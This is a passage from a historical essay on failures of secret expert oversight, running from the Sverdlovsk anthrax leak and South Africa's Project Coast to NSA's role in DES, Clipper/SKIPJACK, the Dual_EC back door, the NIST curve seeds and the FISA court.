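In early April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released a cloud of anthrax spores. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, so the machines ran for several hours without one. At least 66 people died. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases, and some witnesses put the toll at about 105. The exact toll remains uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

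The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for over a decade, but tissue preserved by Russian pathologists helped to show that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Nixon's officials, led an American team that worked with Russian colleagues to establish where the victims had been at the time of the release. The team published its findings in 1994. The cases lay downwind of the plant, which contaminated meat would not explain. People fell ill up to 4 kilometres away and animals up to 50 kilometres away, according to the summary of the evidence in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016).

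Sahl and colleagues then sequenced anthrax DNA from the tissue of two victims. The strain resembled natural Russian ones and showed no sign of genetic engineering. The plant therefore killed dozens of people with an ordinary strain, before genetic engineering had contributed anything.

An accident like this would probably have ended the programme in an open country, because it was evidence of a treaty violation as well as carelessness. The Soviet government instead moved key specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987 to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, 14 kilometres from a town. A team there developed an even deadlier form of anthrax in 1988.

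Internal documents show how the cover story survived. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a foreign ministry proposal of January 5, 1990, to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States. The draft went to 15 people. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict earlier Soviet statements. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. Two Central Committee officials complained that the diplomat responsible had "no right to disclose" such information, even to the other recipients of the draft.

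That May the British and American ambassadors protested about the programme, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote an account of it for Mikhail Gorbachev. Hoffman found the account so selective that he concluded officials were lying to their own president. But Leitenberg found that Gorbachev certainly knew about the illegal programme when he denied its existence to Western leaders. The Spectator (1993) reported that President Yeltsin admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak after the Soviet collapse.

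### Project Coast

South Africa's programme was much smaller, and its overseers failed for a different reason. The apartheid government's military began Project Coast in 1981 to develop chemical and biological weapons, along with protective equipment for its troops in Angola. Dr Wouter Basson ran the project and reported to a management committee that included the head of the defence force, its finance and intelligence chiefs, and the surgeon general (the military's most senior doctor). Basson also sat on the committee.

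Most of what outsiders know about this committee comes from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which South Africa set up after apartheid to investigate human rights abuses. The commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* draws on more than 150 documents, affidavits, interviews and amnesty applications, and on public hearings in June and July 1998.

The work took place in front companies, which looked like private businesses but had the defence force as their main client. Delta G Scientific made chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on poisons and germs. After the companies were running, the committee met only once a year to approve the budget, except in emergencies. The companies hid the programme from the public, but they also put another layer between the committee and the laboratories. The Commission found that the arrangement included a plan to eventually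 privatise the companies, and that the programme had allowed individuals to enrich themselves.

Roodeplaat's head of military research wrote a "sales list" that included anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum toxin in milk. The Commission called these murder weapons. The surgeon general, Niel Knobel, conceded at the hearing that such a list could not belong to a legitimate defensive programme. The Commission found that he had known about the production of murder weapons at the time and had refused to address the concerns people raised, saying the matter was outside his authority.

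The committee's handling of methaqualone, a sedative used in South Africa as a street drug called Mandrax, shows how little it checked. In 1988 Delta G began making 1,000 kilograms of it, supposedly for controlling crowds. Tests that year showed that it acted too slowly to be useful, and the work stopped. Yet at the end of 1991 the committee sent Basson to Croatia to buy another 500 kilograms. Even someone without scientific training could have asked why the military was buying a drug that had already failed its tests. The deal lost millions of rand, and Swiss police arrested Basson over bearer bonds connected with it.

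The Commission concluded that only Basson understood the programme as a whole. It found the military command, and above all Knobel, "grossly negligent" for approving work that they did not understand and "made no effort to understand". Knobel admitted that he had not understood the programme's medical and chemical side. This was particularly damaging because the other officers relied on his judgment as a doctor. Gould (2005), in a history thesis on the programme, also judged the committee's practical and financial oversight weak.

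The Commission's staff could not follow the research papers either, so they asked Peter Folb, head of pharmacology at the University of Cape Town, to help. With him they made sense of the papers in an investigation that had about four months to run. They judged the science "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". The committee could have asked a scientist to read the same papers at any time in the previous decade, although that scientist would have needed courage and permission to see them. The Commission found that the programme's managers had intimidated staff who stepped out of line and threatened their lives.

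Secrecy also almost kept the Commission from finding out what the programme had done. In 1996 Knobel and an intelligence official gave a top secret briefing to a few of its officials with security clearances. They said the programme had been defensive and no longer existed. The Commission got proof that there was more to the programme only in January 1997, when Basson was arrested and investigators seized four trunks of documents.

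Two weeks before the 1998 hearings, the new democratic government asked the Commission to close them because it worried that they would spread weapons knowledge and embarrass countries that had helped the programme. The Commission refused, but let a government lawyer attend to stop witnesses from revealing anything that would help someone make weapons. This kept the dangerous details secret while letting the public hear what the overseers had done.

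The Commission, whose hearings were not a trial, said it had not been able to question Basson thoroughly. In April 2002 a judge cleared him of 46 charges of murder, fraud and drug dealing, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *South Africa* (2002). In May 2026 the Reverend Frank Chikane, whom the apartheid police had poisoned in 1989, told an official inquiry that the state could have prosecuted Basson over such crimes, as Daily Maverick's *Wouter Basson could have been charged for atrocities* (2026) reported.

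### Secrecy or dictatorship?

The Soviet council had plenty of expertise, but its scientists gained money and influence when the programme grew, so adding experts might only have added more people who wanted it to grow. More experts would have helped the South African committee, which had the power to stop Project Coast but relied on its project officer to explain what it was approving.

Both governments were repressive, which may explain the failures better than secrecy does. Brezhnev could have replaced a council that objected. Gorbachev knew enough to stop lying, but he kept lying. The Commission could not tell whether Project Coast's overseers had been ignored or were "complicit" in its crimes, and better information does not restrain people who want poisons to use on their opponents. The United States had also kept much of its germ weapons work secret, but it still gave the weapons up.

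The objection explains why these governments wanted such weapons better than it explains why they were so badly informed about them. The South African military had no interest in paying for useless drugs, and Soviet leaders had no obvious interest in weapons without a clear target, but secrecy kept away the people who might have pointed out these problems.

Democratic governments have made similar mistakes in secret. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. This supported the argument Smirnov was making. Other American agencies did not know about the operation. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish" but doubts that it affected the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents he saw never mention the operation, and no Soviet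 official he interviewed suggested that it had influenced the decision.

The operation ended in mid-1971, a few months after someone at an FBI briefing told the National Security Council about it. When Soviet diplomats suggested limited openness in 1990, the defence minister silenced them within a week. The type of government therefore seems to have mattered most after an insider noticed the problem and spoke up. Secrecy made it less likely that anyone could notice the problem in the first place.

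## 1973 to 1998: Secret review of public encryption

Banks, companies and private citizens had to rely on codes that they could not fully check, whereas few outsiders had to handle the weapons that secret advisers reviewed. The main American expert on codes was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and reads those of other countries. This gave it a conflict of interest much like the AEC's, because a strong public code would protect American banks but foreign governments could use it too.

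### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can unscramble it. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987) writes this as:

C = E(K, P) and P = D(K, C)

P is the original message, K is the key and C is the scrambled message. E and D are the procedures for encrypting and decrypting. A good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows E and D, as long as the key stays secret.

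An attacker can always try every possible key, which is known as a brute-force search. Computers store keys as bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys:

2^48 ≈ 2.8 × 10^14 keys

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys

A 56-bit key has 2^8, or 256, times as many possibilities as a 48-bit key. A machine that could try every 48-bit key in a day would need more than eight months to try every 56-bit key. An attacker can also look for a shortcut, a weakness in the encryption procedure that reveals the key with much less work. A shortcut that a designer puts in on purpose is called a trap door.

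### What NSA changed in the Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian agency, asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It got few replies and asked again in August 1974. This time IBM submitted a cipher, and NBS asked NSA to evaluate it. NBS published the complete cipher in March 1975 and adopted it in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1988 a payments system that handled $1.5 trillion a week was using it to protect messages between banks.

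The DES algorithm was public, but IBM withheld some of the reasons for its design at NSA's request. On NSA's advice, IBM had also shortened the key and changed the "S-boxes", eight tables that each replace six bits with four. The security of DES depends on the S-boxes because the rest of it is simple enough to undo with ordinary algebra. The secrecy led critics to suspect that the tables hid a trap door.

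They also objected to the short key. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128 bits. According to NSA's partly declassified internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the new cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. The history discusses whether the standard could be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with very sophisticated and expensive equipment.

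Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, had guessed much of this. In October 1975 he wrote to NBS that he and his colleague Whitfield Diffie thought an intelligence agency could break DES by brute force. He described a $20 million machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. Together they would try 10^12 keys a second:

7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 10^12 = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

*The Data Encryption Standard* (Smid and Branstad, 1988), an account by two NBS scientists, reports that Hellman and Diffie thought adding eight bits to the 56-bit key would put the search beyond even intelligence agencies' budgets, while removing eight would let almost any organisation of reasonable size do it. By the same arithmetic, Hellman's machine would need about seven months for a 64-bit key and less than five minutes for the 48-bit key that NSA had wanted.

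Experts disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, officials said a search would take 17,000 years on their existing computers. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. NSA probably knew more about this than anyone else, but a frank answer might have revealed which codes it could break.

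According to the National Bureau of Standards, participants at a second workshop, on the mathematics of DES, discussed the "non-random structure" of the S-boxes. Nobody found a trap door. Smid and Branstad write that users and manufacturers agreed that the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but thought it adequate for 10 to 15 years. Some also worried that the government would not let them export products with a different key length.

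### The Senate's review of 1978

In late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees NSA, had its staff investigate. They interviewed scientists and officials inside and outside the government, studied more than 200 pages of documents, and wrote a classified report. The committee gave the public a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

The committee found that NSA "did not tamper with the design" of DES. IBM had invented the cipher and made all the important decisions about it. NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, and had certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness in the cipher. The committee also noted that NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money.

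The committee admitted that it was "in no position to settle scientific arguments" about brute-force attacks. It could only report that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. The summary omitted the reasons for the S-box design, so outsiders still could not rule out a trap door for themselves and had to trust the committee as well as NSA.

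The summary also left out NSA's attempt to get a 48-bit key. It correctly stated that NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but readers could not tell from this that NSA had wanted a key 256 times easier to search for than the 56-bit key adopted. It is unclear whether the committee's staff knew about the attempt. According to NSA's history, the inquiry gave the agency a "clean bill of health" but hardly quieted the academics.

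### A hidden strength and a short key

The critics turned out to be wrong about the S-boxes. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994), one of IBM's designers, then revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had built DES to resist it.

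In this attack, someone chooses two messages that differ in a known way, gets both encrypted with the same secret key, and compares the results. DES mixes the key into a message with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If a and b are matching parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Because the key has cancelled out, the attacker can follow the difference between the messages through the cipher without knowing it, until the difference reaches an S-box. There the attacker has to guess how the difference will change. If a chain of guesses is right often enough, the results start to reveal the key.

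IBM chose tables in which no such guess is right more than a quarter of the time. For a chain that passes through 20 S-boxes, and treating the guesses as independent, the chance of success is at most:

(1/4)^20 ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

Biham and Shamir estimated that an attack on DES would need the victim's machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which made it impractical. The tables that looked non-random at the workshop were designed that way because random ones would have been less safe. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his design, but anyone can check the published tables against the rules he gave.

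He explained that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with NSA because publishing the rules would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. That was a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also kept NSA from defending itself against a false accusation. People who later gave the agency the benefit of the doubt because of DES had reason to regret it over another standard.

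The critics were right that the DES key was too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a DES key in under three days. DES had lasted more than 20 years against attackers who publish their results, so the scientists whom the Senate consulted had given ordinary users sensible advice. But Hellman was worried about intelligence agencies, which don't announce when they break a cipher.

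### Voluntary review of research papers

While the argument over DES continued, NSA was trying to stop university researchers from publishing discoveries about codes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming conference might break arms export rules. His letter gave only his home address. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own, but researchers took the letter as a threat from the agency. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, who could have gone to prison for two years for describing it. The office lifted the order that June after protests.

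NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first considered a law. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill that would have created a board that could restrict publications on cryptography for up to five years, with prison for people who disobeyed. Inman doubted that Congress would pass it and turned to persuasion. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group to look for a compromise.

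According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the group had nine members, including NSA's general counsel. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors could send their papers to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. NSA would promptly suggest any changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the outcome.

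Hellman voted for the plan. Davida was the only member to vote against it. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that voluntary review might be a first step towards compulsory review.

By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, and it settled both cases with the authors. A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994) found that the review, planned as a two-year experiment, was still running after 14 years. NSA had asked for few changes, although some authors had agreed not to publish, and the panel saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reached much the same conclusion. Shamir thanked NSA for helping to lift a secrecy order on one of his patent applications.

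Researchers had good reasons to accept this arrangement because they knew it existed, could appeal and could refuse. It is less clear whether it protected any secrets. NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it had already missed one. The agency had reviewed Ronald Rivest's grant application before he and two colleagues published RSA, a method that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Government cryptographers had secretly discovered the same technique about five years earlier, but the application was worded so generally that NSA returned it without comment, according to the agency's history.

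### The SKIPJACK panel

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. On April 16, 1993, the White House proposed an alternative, a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper that contained a new NSA cipher, SKIPJACK. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal permission could decrypt the calls.

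DES had been public, but SKIPJACK was classified Secret, so the president promised that respected outside experts could examine it and publish their findings. The acting director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly NBS, invited the experts. Five accepted and wrote the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

All five had relevant expertise, but several had ties that a sceptic could object to. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. David Maher worked for AT&T and was helping to put the chip into its telephone device. Stephen Kent, of the technology company BBN, already knew some of the ciphers that NSA used for classified data. Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team that created DES. The fifth was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. These ties do not show that anyone was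 biased, and experts without them were probably hard to find in such a small field. But the government chose all five, and none was a prominent opponent of the plan.

Their access was excellent. From June 21 to 23 they met at a research centre outside the government, where SKIPJACK's designer explained every feature of the cipher and the head of NSA's evaluation team described attempts to break it. NSA staff also briefed them on the rest of the escrow system. The reviewers found everyone "forthcoming". They then worked separately for about four weeks, met again from July 19 to 21, and dated their report July 28.

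Brickell specified a set of tests, which Denning refined and ran at NSA with help from the agency's programmers and suggestions from Hellman. The tests used a Cray supercomputer to check whether SKIPJACK's output looked random and whether it was correlated with the key or the message. Denning also analysed the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The panel looked for unusually weak keys and for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key, and found neither. Kent compared SKIPJACK with NSA's ciphers for classified data, and Tuchman studied how well the chips resisted attempts to take them apart.

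The panel reached three conclusions. The first was that brute force posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years. SKIPJACK's key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, then breaking SKIPJACK would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after:

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

The panel's second conclusion was that there was no significant risk of someone breaking SKIPJACK through a shortcut. Its third was that SKIPJACK would stay strong even if an enemy learned how it worked. The panel still thought the government had to keep the design secret, because publication would reveal NSA's techniques and let manufacturers build compatible devices without the feature that gave the police access.

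Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken "many man-years". They concentrated instead on how NSA had designed and tested SKIPJACK, and added a few tests of their own. Their confidence therefore depended heavily on NSA's account of its own work. They also stressed that a secure cipher did not guarantee a secure system. The panel left the parts of the escrow system that were still being designed for a final report.

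### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories with no access to the classified material, found the best-known flaw in the system. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that NSA staff came to the laboratory to answer questions about key escrow. After he and a colleague published a fair summary of the meeting, NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a computer card that contained the escrow technology. He asked if he could publish whatever he found, and to his surprise the agency agreed.

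Blaze wanted to know how the chips stopped people from using SKIPJACK while avoiding the wiretap feature. Before each conversation, the sender's chip transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It had three parts:

32 bits to identify the chip + 80 bits for the encrypted key to the conversation + a 16-bit checksum = 128 bits

The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. It did not have the sender's secret chip key, so it could not check whether the encrypted key inside the field was real. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data that lets a receiver detect errors or tampering. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values.

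A cheat could therefore have a computer feed random fields to a chip until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The receiver's chip would accept that field too, and SKIPJACK would still protect the call, but investigators who intercepted the field could not use it to decrypt the call.

Blaze sent his paper to NSA, whose staff were "extremely good natured" about it, and it drew public attention when the *New York Times* prepared a story that spring. NIST (1994) replied in June that the technology had met the government's "basic design objective" of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That was true for people who used the chips as intended. Criminals were the most likely to cheat, although critics had already pointed out that they could also avoid Clipper altogether and use another cipher.

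The flaw badly weakened one of the panel's reasons for secrecy. Brickell and colleagues had feared that people who knew the cipher would build devices without police access, but Blaze showed that people could avoid police access using the government's own chip, without knowing the cipher. The flaw did not contradict the panel's findings about SKIPJACK, because it did not make anyone's conversations easier to spy on.

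### What the panel got right

NSA declassified SKIPJACK on June 24, 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. SKIPJACK scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often measure a cipher's safety margin by how many rounds they can break. Within a day, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described an attack on a 16-round version that was faster than trying every key. A week later, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), the same team removed 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations and found that a personal computer could break the result in seconds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir then extended their work to 31 of the 32 rounds, although that attack was only slightly faster than trying every key.

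None of these attacks broke the full cipher, so the panel's second conclusion still held, but by a much smaller margin than readers of the 1993 report had reason to expect. The panel had found "no significant risk" of a shortcut after about five weeks, and outsiders with the published design came within one round of finding one. NSA may have calculated exactly how many rounds the cipher needed, but the panel did not tell the public that the margin was so small.

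The third conclusion was also right, since publication did not make SKIPJACK practical to break. The first conclusion was somewhat optimistic, because it was based on DES being unbreakable in 1993. If the cost of computing kept halving every 18 months, someone with the $250,000 it took to break DES in 1998 could break SKIPJACK in 2034. A government willing to spend 1,000 times as much could break it about 15 years earlier, in 2019, slightly before the panel's 30 years were up.

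The interim report did not cover the checksum flaw, which Blaze found by experimenting with a card. The panel's cleared members could have looked for it, since NSA had briefed them on the access field in June 1993, but they had a narrower question and a few weeks to answer it, and they either missed the flaw or had not yet considered it. The panel also had no mandate to ask whether the government should hold everyone's keys, which was what many critics cared about most. NIST adopted the escrow standard in February 1994 although almost all the written comments it received opposed it, and AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with it.

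## 1999 to 2026: Hidden review of codes, surveillance and telecoms equipment

After Clipper failed, NSA could still influence public codes by helping NIST write its standards. In the late 1990s the two agencies began working on standards for random number generators through a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC, which almost certainly contained a back door, a hidden way for NSA to predict the numbers. NIST approved it despite several warnings.

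### How two constants can hide a back door

Encryption needs random numbers because a key is useless if someone can guess it. Computers have few sources of true randomness, so a random number generator expands a small random starting value into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and updates it after each output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

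Dual_EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. If P is a point and s is a whole number, sP means P added to itself s times. Computing sP is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get back to s from P and sP. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. If x(P) means the first coordinate of P, the generator uses its state s to produce:

output = x(sQ)

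new state = x(sP)

Someone who sees the output can work out the point sQ from the equation of the curve, but should not be able to get from there to sP. That changes if the person who chose the two points knows a secret number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the observed point by d gives:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's new state, so the attacker can predict all later output. The standard drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possible values for the missing bits.

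In *Dual EC*, a history of the standard, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and others tested the attack on software that encrypts web traffic. They did not know NSA's secret number, so they replaced the constants with ones whose relation they knew. A cluster of 16 processors broke a connection in under three seconds with one version of RSA Security's software. Breaking a connection with the other products that used Dual_EC without modification took at most one to three hours, depending on the product.

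### The warnings that NIST received

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in October 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, a colleague on the ANSI committee, replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number that opens the back door. Johnson added that the committee could have generated Q openly, but that NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

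Two cryptographers at the company Certicom described the back door in a patent filing dated January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the ANSI committee about it the same year. NSA answered that it had generated the constants in a "secure, classified way". It wanted to keep them because the Defense Department already had devices that used them. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who later reviewed the case, thought this argument was very weak, because two devices can communicate even if they use different random number generators. NIST could have allowed other constants without breaking any existing device.

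NIST instead added an appendix that explained how users could generate their own constants but advised against it. Products also had to use NSA's constants to get government certification. In early 2006 academic researchers found a separate fault, a slight bias in the output. Discarding more bits would have fixed it and also made the back door impractical, but NSA said the fix was unnecessary. NIST published the standard that June without listing NSA as an author.

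Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in a short conference talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. In every experiment they ran, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had the secret number. That November, Schneier took the warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the standard.

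Everyone could now see that the back door was possible, but only NSA knew whether it had the number needed to use it. Cryptographers had faced similar uncertainty about the unexplained tables in the Data Encryption Standard, which turned out to make the cipher stronger. That history gave NIST some reason to trust NSA, but NIST had no need to take the risk, since it could have generated new constants in public with little effort.

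### The disclosures of 2013

On September 5, 2013, newspapers reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. According to the *New York Times*, NSA had written the random number standard and privately called getting it adopted "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC, and it removed the generator from its draft standard the following April.

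NIST's testing programme had certified more than 50 products that contained Dual_EC, and it was the default in RSA Security's software. Most cryptographers had assumed since 2007 that nobody used it, because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In December 2013, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default.

NSA has never admitted to a back door, and nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected others to avoid it because it was ugly and slow. Bernstein and colleagues point out that his account explains neither the payment nor why NSA stopped Johnson from discussing another way to choose Q.

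A back door meant to help only NSA catch spies could also help others, as an incident at Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, shows. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a constant of Juniper's own. Outside researchers found that someone had replaced that constant. Whoever did it could probably read traffic that passed through the firewalls, and needed to change only one number because the design already allowed for a back door.

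### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong, and the committee recruited seven experts. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. The committee published their reports with its own recommendations in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which helped readers see where the experts disagreed.

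Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that NSA had created a back door. He found that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, called the standard "the smoking gun". Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the standard, but he could find no clear justification for keeping the origin of the constants secret. Preneel judged NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

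The experts had good reason to be unsure. NIST's staff answered their questions candidly, but they wrote most of their reports without the original correspondence between NIST and NSA, because NSA was still reviewing it for release and NIST could not control that process. NSA also sent nobody to the experts' main meeting. NSA, the agency at the centre of the affair, therefore had some control over what the experts could see, while their review covered only NIST's conduct.

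Dual_EC is an example of capture through expertise. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves. In a draft of the ANSI standard, Kelsey noted the limits of his knowledge and asked "one of the NSA guys" to check his text. NIST was supposed to judge NSA's proposal but needed NSA to explain it. Nobody had to bribe or threaten NIST's staff, although Preneel noted that the experts could not rule out pressure.

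NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The second question is much better because outsiders can answer it without guessing NSA's motives or seeing its files.

The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject NSA's advice. Rivest suggested a team of about 40, and wanted NIST to ask NSA whether it knew of problems in any other standard. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, announced that NIST would name NSA staff as authors when they helped write a document, and would require public analysis of any algorithm from NSA. He thought new procedures were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC, and that NIST needed more independent expertise and a change of culture. A 2002 law directs NIST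 to consult NSA, as NIST noted in its statement on the review, so it could not simply stop talking to the agency.

### The unexplained seeds

The leaks also made people suspicious of a much more important standard. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. One of the curves, P-256, now helps secure much of the web. NSA had supplied the seeds, the numbers used to generate the curves, without saying where the seeds came from.

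The public method for turning a seed into a curve used a one-way function, so nobody could choose a curve and work backwards to its seed. But someone could try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. Felten's report gave the example that if NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it would need to try about a million seeds to find one it could break.

NSA could have prevented this suspicion by explaining in a sentence or two in 1997 where the seeds came from, but by the time people asked, nobody could remember. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the best story, that NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". NIST told a researcher who made a freedom of information request in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves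 over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas died in early 2023.

In October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, worked out how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to check it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) traces the seed for P-256 to a clock reading of 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997.

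This leaves much less room for a trick. The best-known theory of how NSA might have rigged the curves required a choice among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda assumed generously that NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed:

63,072,000 seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion, or about 2^30

That is about a trillion times too few. It does not fully rule out Felten's example, because a billion choices are enough to find a one-in-a-million curve. But a weakness that common would probably have turned up in more than 25 years of public research. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) had already made a similar argument in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, which Valsorda found convincing. One small remaining puzzle is that NSA seems to have skipped about half of the valid seeds, and nobody knows why.

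Most specialists had trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound encryption, which was part of the reason for his bounty. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the suspicion was reasonable because NSA had put a back door in Dual_EC. NSA had supplied unexplained numbers for both standards, so its secrecy about the curves drew suspicion even though it had nothing to hide there, because outsiders could not tell which numbers were safe.

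### A court that hears one side

NIST could have asked outside cryptographers about NSA's constants, but the judges who review secret surveillance in the United States have had fewer people to ask. Congress created their court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed decades of government spying on Americans. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. Unlike an advisory body, the court can refuse permission for surveillance, but it normally hears only from the government, in secret.

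Ordinary judges also approve search warrants after hearing only one side. But if the police find something and the case goes to trial, the defendant learns about the search and can challenge it. Most targets of foreign intelligence surveillance never find out about it, so a false statement in an application can easily stay hidden.

The court's judges refused only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but they had more influence than that figure suggests, because the government often changes or withdraws an application when they object. Judge Reggie Walton, who then led the court, told senators in 2013 that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of applications over three months. Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it refused so few applications, but its dependence on the government to tell it the truth was a more serious problem.

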